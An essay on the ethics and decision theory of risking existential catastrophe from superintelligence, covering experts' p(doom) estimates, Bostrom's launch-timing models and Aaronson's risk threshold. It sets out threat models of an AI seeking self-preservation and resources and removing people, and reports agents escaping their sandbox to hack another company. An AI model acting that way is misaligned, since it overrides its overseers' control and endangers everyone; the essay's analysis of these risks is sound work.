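# Who may decide to risk humanity's future on advanced AI

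## What is being decided, and who decides it now

A few companies are trying to build superintelligence, artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Meta, which has a division named Superintelligence Labs. Some of their leaders and researchers say publicly that the technology could kill everyone or leave humanity with no control over its future. Philosophers, engineers and politicians disagree about whether anyone may take that risk on behalf of everyone else, and about who would have the authority to decide.

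### Terms

Advanced AI means superintelligence and the systems that lead up to it. A developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable of these systems. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The definition includes loss of control because, like extinction, it leaves nobody able to correct the mistake.

In everyday speech, "risk" means that something bad may happen. Decision theorists speak of a decision under risk only when the probabilities are available, and of a decision under uncertainty when they are missing or only partly known. By that standard, hardly any real decision is made under risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the clear cases are textbook ones with fair dice and coins, and anyone who puts a single probability on a real event is simplifying. The simplification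 does little harm for a machine part with a long record of use, but more for a new type of part. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so quoting a single probability for its dangers is among the most harmful of these simplifications.

Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm by one's own action. Someone who drops a brick from a high building without looking down imposes a risk on the people in the street, even if they aim at nobody and the brick hits nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that the morality of a risk depends on more than probabilities and outcomes. It also matters whether people chose the risk themselves, accepted it from someone else, or had it forced on them. An engineer who fears superintelligence but works on it anyway has at least chosen to be involved, unlike a farmer in Bolivia.

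### Why AI might cause a catastrophe

The case for taking the danger seriously depends on what such systems could do and what they would aim at. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) argues that evolution probably did not bring human intelligence anywhere near the limit, and that if thinking is a matter of processing information, a computer can do it too. A machine could therefore far surpass people at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. This may happen fairly soon, though Häggström grants that the timing is open to debate. Such a machine need not share human aims, because high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Nearly every goal also gives a system reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both help it reach the goal. People who could switch it off, or who need the same resources, are then obstacles. Geoffrey Hinton,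 a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his research on neural networks, puts the argument more briefly, saying that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (quoted in Ma 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Lacking a body would not stop an AI for long, because with internet access it could persuade or hire people to act for it. Researchers call the work of making an AI's goals match human ones "alignment". Even a perfectly obedient system could lead to disaster if people used it to design a virus or attack infrastructure.

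### How likely people say it is

Insiders call a person's best guess at the probability of such a catastrophe their p(doom). These guesses reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned on X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote in a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

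On 9 September the BBC asked Hinton about Hubinger's figure. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he answered, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," and thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a remark Axios repeated in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

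These people are describing different outcomes over different periods, so averaging their estimates would not give the probability of any one event. Hubinger means the death of all humans within ten years. Hinton's usual range, 10 to 20%, covers the next few decades. Amodei sets no date and includes less severe outcomes. New Humanist quotes him giving 10 to 25% for AI going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which a good part of humanity might survive. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same September, gives no number. He expects that if developers build superintelligence without better alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die.

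Estimates of p(doom) vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports a figure of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 50%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who shared computing's 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, says any estimate is a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

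Surveys do not narrow this much. In the newest, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts how likely AI was to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 21%, in the chart that Scribner prints. False information is on the same list, at 12.8%, so "catastrophic harm" must include much that falls short of extinction. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about existential catastrophe more directly, using several wordings. For one wording, New Humanist reports a median answer of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment within a hundred years. For another, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. That implies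 a median of 10% or more, at least twice the other, so these estimates are rough and depend heavily on how the question is worded.

No accepted method yields any of these numbers, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency and no tested theory from which to derive a probability. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has attacked Hinton on this ground, saying that the figure rests on neither science nor research and that a scientist's saying it does not make it scientific. Hinton himself told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". His reply to Huang, in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), is that he is not making a prediction. He says he uses a number to make people grasp that something extremely serious could really happen, since nobody gets into a car after hearing that it has a 10%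 chance of rolling over. Speaking to Channel 4 News for *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, he described the risk simply as "a significant chance".

Huang and Hinton agree that there is no method for estimating the risk, but they draw different conclusions from that. Huang's complaint applies as much to an estimate of 0.1% as to one of 10%, and LeCun's comparison with nuclear war is, by his own account, also a guess. Sceptics need a reason to think the danger is small, and some have offered one. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued that an AI would need four distinct capabilities to threaten extinction, and that these would take long enough to develop for people to respond. IBTimes UK also points out that two premises of the extinction scenarios, that AI will outwit humans and that its goals will conflict with theirs, remain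 unproven for a superintelligence.

Existing systems give neither camp strong evidence. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as Scribner summarises it, found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. But in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of the closed environment that was supposed to hold them and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Hinton treats this as science fiction come true. The incident shows that present systems can overstep the limits their makers set, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a later system could resist everybody at once.

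The Indian Express column *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, by the corporate adviser Sridharan, observes that the people issuing the warnings are also in the race and have a commercial interest in the rules. That is a fair reason to discount what a chief executive says. It applies less to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, or to Coxon, who gave up his job and said he was leaving the industry.

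### What depends on the number

Most of the moral argument depends on the risk being substantial. As an example of a negligible risk, Häggström gives a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance that a new model ends civilisation, which would be too small to worry about. Someone crossing a street probably has a greater chance of setting off a world catastrophe through some freak chain of events, and nobody asks the world's permission to cross a street. It is hard to say where between 10<sup>-30</sup> and Hubinger's figure the risk stops being acceptable.

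The question of who decides matters even to a reader who suspects that the danger is slight, for two reasons. First, even if superintelligence went well, it would upend work and most of social life, and Häggström thinks it unjust to do this to people without clear democratic consent. This complaint is much milder than the complaint about risking catastrophe. Second, the developers' own beliefs matter, just as we judge the man with the brick partly by what he thought was below him. If he believed there was a one in ten chance of a crowd, he is hardly excused because the street turned out to be empty, or because a better-informed person would have known it was. Developers who put the risk at 10% or more are in a similar position, and cannot defend themselves by citing LeCun unless they have come to agree with him.

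### Who decides now

At present the developers decide. Häggström's example is OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, the company concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources without human help. It released the model even though it also said that the risks needed further research.

Häggström compares this to July 1945, when the Manhattan Project was about to test the first atomic bomb. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the possibility and found it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The people in charge went ahead with the test without knowing what we know now, that the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere.

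The fact that nothing happened does not show that either decision was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of engineers who send a very heavy load over a bridge without reinforcing it first, although it has a 50% chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, but few people would say that the engineers decided well.

The same companies decide when to hold back. In 2026 OpenAI paused training and shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions may have been correct, and people who fear the technology may welcome them. But OpenAI made them alone, and a company with that authority can also decide alone to resume training.

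OpenAI has rules for such choices. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, the company tested its models for dangerous abilities in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and acting autonomously. It rated each area from low to critical, and the highest rating determined what OpenAI could do with the model, including whether it could release it. Anthropic and Google adopted similar schemes. These rules may well restrain a company in a hurry, but the company still makes the decision, because it writes the rules, does the testing, and can revise the rules, as OpenAI since has.

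Some objections to this arrangement come from inside the AI companies. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that the researcher, Coxon, said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Legislators have proposed taking the decision away from the companies, but for now the companies still make it.

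### Three questions that people run together

A sentence about "gambling with our lives" can raise three different questions. The first is whether the gamble is worth taking, given what superintelligence might bring and what it might destroy. The second is whether anyone may impose it on people who have not agreed to it. The third is who has the authority to decide. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others.

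Suppose a company owns a dam above a village. It could double the village's electricity supply by raising the water level, but there is a small chance that the dam would give way. Suppose also that the engineers have calculated the risk correctly and that the gamble is a good one, even for the villagers. One night the company raises the water without telling anyone. Even though the gamble is good, the villagers have a complaint because the company had no right to take it for them, and ten years without a flood would not change that.

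Suppose instead that the village council approves the plan by majority vote. This may settle the question of authority if the council has legitimacy, meaning the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others. The family in the house directly below the dam voted against the plan. They can accept that the council was the proper body to decide and still ask whether brighter streets for their neighbours are reason enough to put their children in danger. Legitimacy also doesn't guarantee a good decision, since the council may have misread the report on the concrete.

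Whether a risk from AI is worth taking is a separate question from whether the people exposed to it have agreed to take it. Hinton's car analogy shows that a 10% risk is a bad bet for a passenger, but a passenger can refuse to get in. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The jump would be reckless, but the driver asks the passengers first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked very few, if any, of the eight billion people concerned, and that would be just as true if superintelligence were an excellent bet.

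In November 2026, Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might lose control of superintelligence and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed, Common Dreams reports, but noted that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that a government should make it do so. Wang's appeal left the industry to decide how much risk to take, and Fithian was asking why that decision should belong to the industry.

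How much the answers differ depends on the odds. At Soares's figure they hardly differ, because few people would accept a greater than 50% chance of extinction, whoever authorised it. At 1%, or even 10%, someone who expects enormous benefits could think the risk worth taking and still deny that a company may take it for everybody.

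## Whether the benefits could be worth the risk

People who think the gamble could be worth taking usually point to what superintelligence might cure. Nick Bostrom makes the fullest argument of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom is a philosopher known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and he has not withdrawn that warning. But he argues that people alive today might gain, on average, from the launch of superintelligence even if it would probably kill them.

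"On average" refers to expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a one in ten chance of living another 1,000 years, with immediate death otherwise, has an expected value of 100 years. That is more years than anyone can expect to have left now, yet many people would refuse the gamble. Much of the dispute is about whether refusing would be a mistake.

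### Surgery or Russian roulette

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue against building superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, most of us within a few decades. About 170,000 people die each day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year.

Superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths if its goals matched ours. Bostrom imagines it curing every disease, regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's patients have lost, and restoring old people to youthful health. It could also help avoid wars and counter new biological weapons.

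Critics often compare AI development to Russian roulette, which is safe to refuse. Bostrom compares it instead to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation might kill the patient, but if it works, it brings many years of better health. Such a patient can sensibly accept a risk that would be mad for a healthy person to take.

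Most people are not in the position of the patient, who has months to live. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. A closer match would be a healthy 33-year-old deciding whether to have an untested operation that might bring centuries of youth. In either case, the patient's death would leave the rest of humanity alive. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations by taking a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now. In 2003 he argued that on an impersonal view, which also counts lives that may never begin, even a very long delay could be right if it made extinction less likely.

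If superintelligence would have saved everyone who dies in a given year, delaying it by a year would mean 62 million preventable deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. Counting deaths alone, a year's delay is worthwhile if the extra safety work lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. It is hard to say whether it would while the risk itself is a guess, so the daily death toll does not show that we should hurry, even though it makes delay look terrible.

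### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, we either launch superintelligence now or never build it. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 more years without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at around 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At a constant yearly risk, life expectancy is one divided by the risk, which gives about 1,400 years. He considers this conservative, since superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents and suicides that kill 20-year-olds.

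Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even a launch with a 90% risk of killing everyone would offer 140 years in expectation, against 40 without it.

The limit is so high because success would add so many years of life. If it added only 20, so that people could expect to live 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. That is still higher than Hinton's and Amodei's estimates of the danger.

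The general formula also allows for life getting better as well as longer:

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch. The weights *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> stand for how good a year of life is before and after. In the main example *m*<sub>0</sub> is 1/40, or 0.025, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. A life with a constant death rate *m* lasts 1/*m* years on average, so *q*/*m* is the number of years a person can expect, weighted by their quality. The formula compares that total before and after. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these limits:

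| Years expected after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In this model, the only way to fail is for everyone to die. It leaves out a permanent loss of control that people survive. Bostrom thinks this makes his limits too strict, if anything, because an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everybody. But that reasoning holds only if the survivors' lives are worth living. Both quality weights are positive, so the model cannot represent an outcome worse than death.

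### How long to wait

Few people who want to slow AI down want to rule out superintelligence forever. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. His next model therefore includes the option of delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk.

Suppose that launching today carries a risk *p*<sub>0</sub> and that research shrinks it at a continuous rate *r*, so that after *t* years the risk is *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. The delay that gives people alive today the most expected years is

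*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Otherwise, under the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*). If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and this threshold is about 19%.

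In the model, 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting and so miss their 1,400 years of life. A year of research lowers a 10% risk by only about one percentage point, which is too little to make up for that loss, but it lowers a 50% risk by about five points, which is enough to make waiting worthwhile.

The table gives the best delay for different starting risks (across) and different rates of safety progress (down).

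| Share of risk removed each year | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | now | now | never |
| 0.1% | now | now | now | now | now | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | now | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | now | now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | now | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
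| 90% | now | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 1.7 months | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

These figures are as published in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, except the one for a 95% risk and 1% progress. The paper lists 14.3 years for that case, the same as for an 80% risk, but its formula gives 31.4 years.

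Very slow progress in reducing the risk favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours one because the work is soon done. Long delays are justified only at rates in between. The 97% limit is therefore of little use once waiting is an option. A 50% risk is far below that limit, but it justifies waiting more than nine years if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If launching today carried a 10% risk, roughly Hubinger's figure for the next decade, the formula would favour waiting only if research removed at least a fifth of the remaining risk each year.

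The model assumes that people die more than three times as fast as they do, so it overstates the harm of short delays. Its death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day gives 62 million, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The average of 40 remaining years is about right, but most people spend most of those years at low risk and die towards the end. The error does not affect the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on the total remaining years. With the actual death rate and 10% progress a year, however, the same rule gives a launch threshold of about 6% risk instead of 19%. A starting risk of 10% would then justify a wait of a few years.

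### Discounting and diminishing value

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as a year of life now. Many people care less about what happens further in the future, and Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3% a year. In the simple model, this shrinks a life expectancy of 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, and one of 40 years to about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97% to about 44%.

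Discounting usually favours delay, since the danger is near and most of the reward is far away. With a 50% risk and 1% progress a year, discounting raises the best delay in Bostrom's model from zero to 29 years. But if life after success would be twice as good as life now, waiting also postpones the improvement, and the best choice is again to launch at once. A higher discount rate can then shorten the best delay. With a 50% risk and 10% progress a year, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good, but lengthens it from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life stays as good as it is now.

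Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many left. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, even though refusing would give them the same expected number of years. Bostrom represents this with a standard utility function, *u*(*y*) = *y*<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ). Here *y* is the discounted, quality-weighted number of years, and γ measures how quickly extra years lose value, with zero meaning that they lose none. He takes 0.26 as a typical value of γ from health economics.

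With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after success, this adjustment lowers the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching from about 72% to about 61%. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, the best delay rises from zero to 1.1 years. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the results.

A γ of 0.26 probably doesn't amount to substantial risk aversion when the stake is one's life. Without discounting, a person with that γ and 40 years left to live would accept a coin toss between immediate death and having anything more than about 102 years left. Many people would surely refuse. Nobody has chosen between 40 years and 1,400, so applying estimates from health economics to lives of that length is speculative.

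### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built the system and before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its help. His scenarios assume that research removes risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years and 25% for the year after that. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% for five years, and to 2% from then on.

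Under these assumptions, short pauses do best. If the system existed today and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, which would roughly halve the risk. If it carried a 50% risk and later progress was slow, the best pause would again be 1.3 years, and the developers would then launch at a risk of about 26%. Bostrom also considers developers who could speed up building the system. If superintelligence was ten years away, with an initial risk of 20% and research removing 5% of that risk each year, they should rush to build the system, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" to sum up his advice to build the system quickly and then pause before launching it.

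The pause lengths that recur throughout these results, 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, are exactly the points at which the assumed rate of progress drops. The advice to pause late and briefly therefore depends on a guess about when safety research will be most productive. The guess is reasonable, since a system that does not exist cannot be tested. But someone who expected the crucial discoveries to take decades of theory would draw a different conclusion from the same model.

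Bostrom also considers developers who do not know how risky a system is, but can test it and wait longer if it fails. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the average risk at launch between 4.2% and 20.6%, depending on the scenario, even when developers act on the results. He assumes rather weak tests, which could not easily distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could drive AI development into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Hardware might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends.

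### Extinction risk in exchange for growth

The prospect of longer lives matters more to this case than that of wealth. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones first considered the trade-off in terms of wealth. As Bostrom summarises it, Jones imagines a planner who wants to maximise total well-being and must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The longer it runs, the richer people become and the more the risk adds up. A yearly risk of 1% comes to about 10% over ten years and 33% over forty.

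Jones finds that the best length of time to run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. We can describe this with γ by applying to income the function that Bostrom uses for years of life. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, so the total gain from growth has no limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so all future growth together can never be worth more than twice the first doubling. A planner with a γ of 1 may therefore run the AI for decades at a risk that a planner with a γ of 2 would refuse from the start.

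The planner tolerates a much higher total risk when Jones assumes the AI also reduces ordinary deaths. Rich people gain little from more money, but they still value extra years of life. Lives saved also offset lives risked directly, without converting money into lives. By Bostrom's formula, launching an AI that halved the death rate would raise life expectancy at any risk below 50%, even if nobody became richer.

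A third approach is to set aside personal gains and ask what would best protect humanity as a whole. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) treats superintelligence as a defence against other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered viruses. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year's delay improves the odds of a safe launch by more than the chance that something else destroys us that year. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish people to accept more. A few per cent is a serious risk, but it is far below 97%, and most of the difference comes from the 1,400-year lives.

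### What life-years leave out

In the models, all that matters to a person is the number and quality of their years. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this replaces what people want with a measure of their well-being. If ordinary people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects they would find the question crazy and not accept even 1%. He calls it paternalism to reply that people are confused about their own interests and would accept the gamble if they thought clearly, and he rejects a version of it that offers people longer lives at a 95% risk of killing them all.

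He has no survey to support his guess. His 95% is also an extreme case, since Bostrom's timing model recommends an immediate launch at that risk only if safety research achieves nothing and nobody discounts the future. But people clearly care about more than how many years they live. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader mentioned people wanting their children to have happy lives, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that superintelligence could explain the world to us better than anyone does now. He also thinks that concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

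The wish that humanity should continue does not cancel out in this way, and Bostrom left it for a separate analysis. Even a modest wish of this kind changes the results. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice under his formula is to wait eight months and launch at a risk of about 19%. If people would give up a tenth of their expected years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about eleven years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

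An average also doesn't show how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that *x* could equally be the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. The simple model therefore gives the same result, 140 expected years per person, for a 90% risk of killing everyone and for a launch that is certain to kill 90% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would defend the second launch.

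The benefits might be just as uneven. Suppose only one person in ten received the treatment and the rest lived as long as they would have anyway. Launching would still raise average life expectancy if the risk were below about 77%, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no extra years. The trade-off also differs between young and old people.

A different objection is that a life can be complete. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond it. He grants that this would justify significantly longer delays. He rejects the view because people associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That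 is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it hardly shows that a person's thousandth year would be worth as much as their fiftieth.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

The argument also depends on superintelligence being the best route to longer lives. If ordinary medicine could extend lives as much, people would lose much less by waiting, as Bostrom accepts. If we became confident that research already under way would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years and launch superintelligence when it was much safer, since most people alive today could expect to live to see it.

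He also calculates the best pause if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as developers had built the system, before they launched it. In the scenario where a 50% risk called for a pause of 1.3 years, the best pause becomes 6.3 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.9 years if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%.

But Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. In his main tables, he assumes that people keep dying at today's rate until the launch, which in effect sets the probability at zero. This matters because delaying superintelligence need not delay medicine. He says that less advanced or more specialised AI might produce effective treatments for ageing, though he thinks this is more plausible if superintelligence is decades away.

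He doubts that near-superintelligent systems would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach the whole world. Treatments designed by a superintelligence might face the same obstacles. Yet in the models, the death rate drops on the day of launch.

### Bostrom's own view

Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that we should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that hurrying would maximise the expected years of life for people alive today, if certain assumptions hold. Häggström worries most that politicians and AI executives will remember only the bold claim. He is also shocked that the paper doesn't mention consent.

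Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself. In the discussion of the paper, he adds that the person-affecting view is not "the one I would all-things-considered endorse". He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics, and worth examining separately. When a reader predicts that people will quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration, he agrees that this is plausible. He also says that in the surgery analogy the patient, not a planner, makes the final decision, and that working out the odds only helps the patient to make it.

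Bostrom's wording is not always this cautious. In the copy of the paper on his website, he writes that it is "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the copy he posted for discussion, he writes only that this is "plausible". The models support only the weaker claim, because a 3% discount rate can lower the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%, and a more realistic death rate can change their result from launching immediately to waiting several years.

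## How much risk of catastrophe would be tolerable

Bostrom's limits are break-even points, which regulators of dangerous technologies seldom look for. Regulators instead set a risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe they will accept from an action, and they usually set it so low that few people would call the action a gamble.

The tolerable risk cannot be zero, since even crossing a street carries a minute chance of setting off a catastrophe. Häggström cites a real case from Sarajevo in 1914, when a driver's wrong turn brought Archduke Franz Ferdinand to his assassin, and the murder led to the First World War. Giving up AI would carry some risk too, because AI might have prevented a pandemic or a war. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that no gain could justify staking humanity's existence, but even his followers have to say what chance of losing it is too small to count.

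### Aaronson's 2%

Few people name their own threshold, but Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI working on safety, did so in *Should GPT exist?* (2023). He defined a person's "Faust parameter", after the scholar who trades his soul for knowledge, as the highest probability of existential catastrophe the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

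His main reason is curiosity. A system clever enough to be terrifying would probably also be clever enough to prove theorems we can't, and might find the true quantum theory of gravity. He also distrusts people who are sure a technology must be stopped. In his view, the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s pushed the world towards fossil fuels and climate change, though they thought they were saving it.

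Some readers took Aaronson's 2% as his estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), he explained that he had meant the risk he would accept. He then gave an estimate, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, which he believed was already in serious danger from nuclear war, climate change and other causes. So he favoured going ahead, "with extreme caution".

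The argument that advanced AI could save humanity from other dangers is better than the argument from curiosity, because it weighs lives against lives. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of destroying itself this century without advanced AI, and AI would halve that chance. Accepting a 2% risk from AI would then make us safer overall, provided no less dangerous remedy would work as well. But this argument doesn't make 2% a general limit, because the tolerable risk is however much AI reduces other risks, which might be 5 percentage points or close to nothing.

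Curiosity alone has to justify the 2% risk. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of killing everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Hardly anyone would accept 160 million certain deaths in return for a theory of quantum gravity, so anyone who would accept the 2% risk for it needs to explain why that is so much better.

Häggström does the same calculation for a risk of one in a million. Multiplied by eight billion people, it gives 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a great many for a single product. Yet he hesitates to call such a risk forbidden on this ground alone. Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning to argue that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs anything we might give up on earth, and many philosophers suspect that something goes wrong when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous stake. If we also count the 10<sup>16</sup> people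 who might live on Earth in future, the 8,000 expected deaths become ten billion. On some estimates of the future population, even a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup> gives trillions of expected deaths, so the same reasoning would forbid even crossing a street.

Häggström therefore gives the 8,000 deaths serious weight without treating them as decisive. He doesn't give a figure for his own Faust parameter, but says it is far above 10<sup>-30</sup> and far below the present risk from AI, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. A developer who believes the risk is that large can't use the doubts about Pascal's arithmetic to dismiss it, since surgeons and insurers routinely multiply by probabilities like 2% or 10% without controversy.

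### When the gamble is repeated

Aaronson's bargain involves taking a 2% risk once. Häggström warns that if a company accepted that risk with each new model, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after a few dozen releases. If every release carries a risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 2% risk and 35 releases, this is 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49%. The table shows the total risk of catastrophe for other cases.

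| Risk per release | 10 releases | 35 releases | 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.0035% | 0.01% |

Several companies each release several models a year, so together they soon reach 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2% across those 35, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

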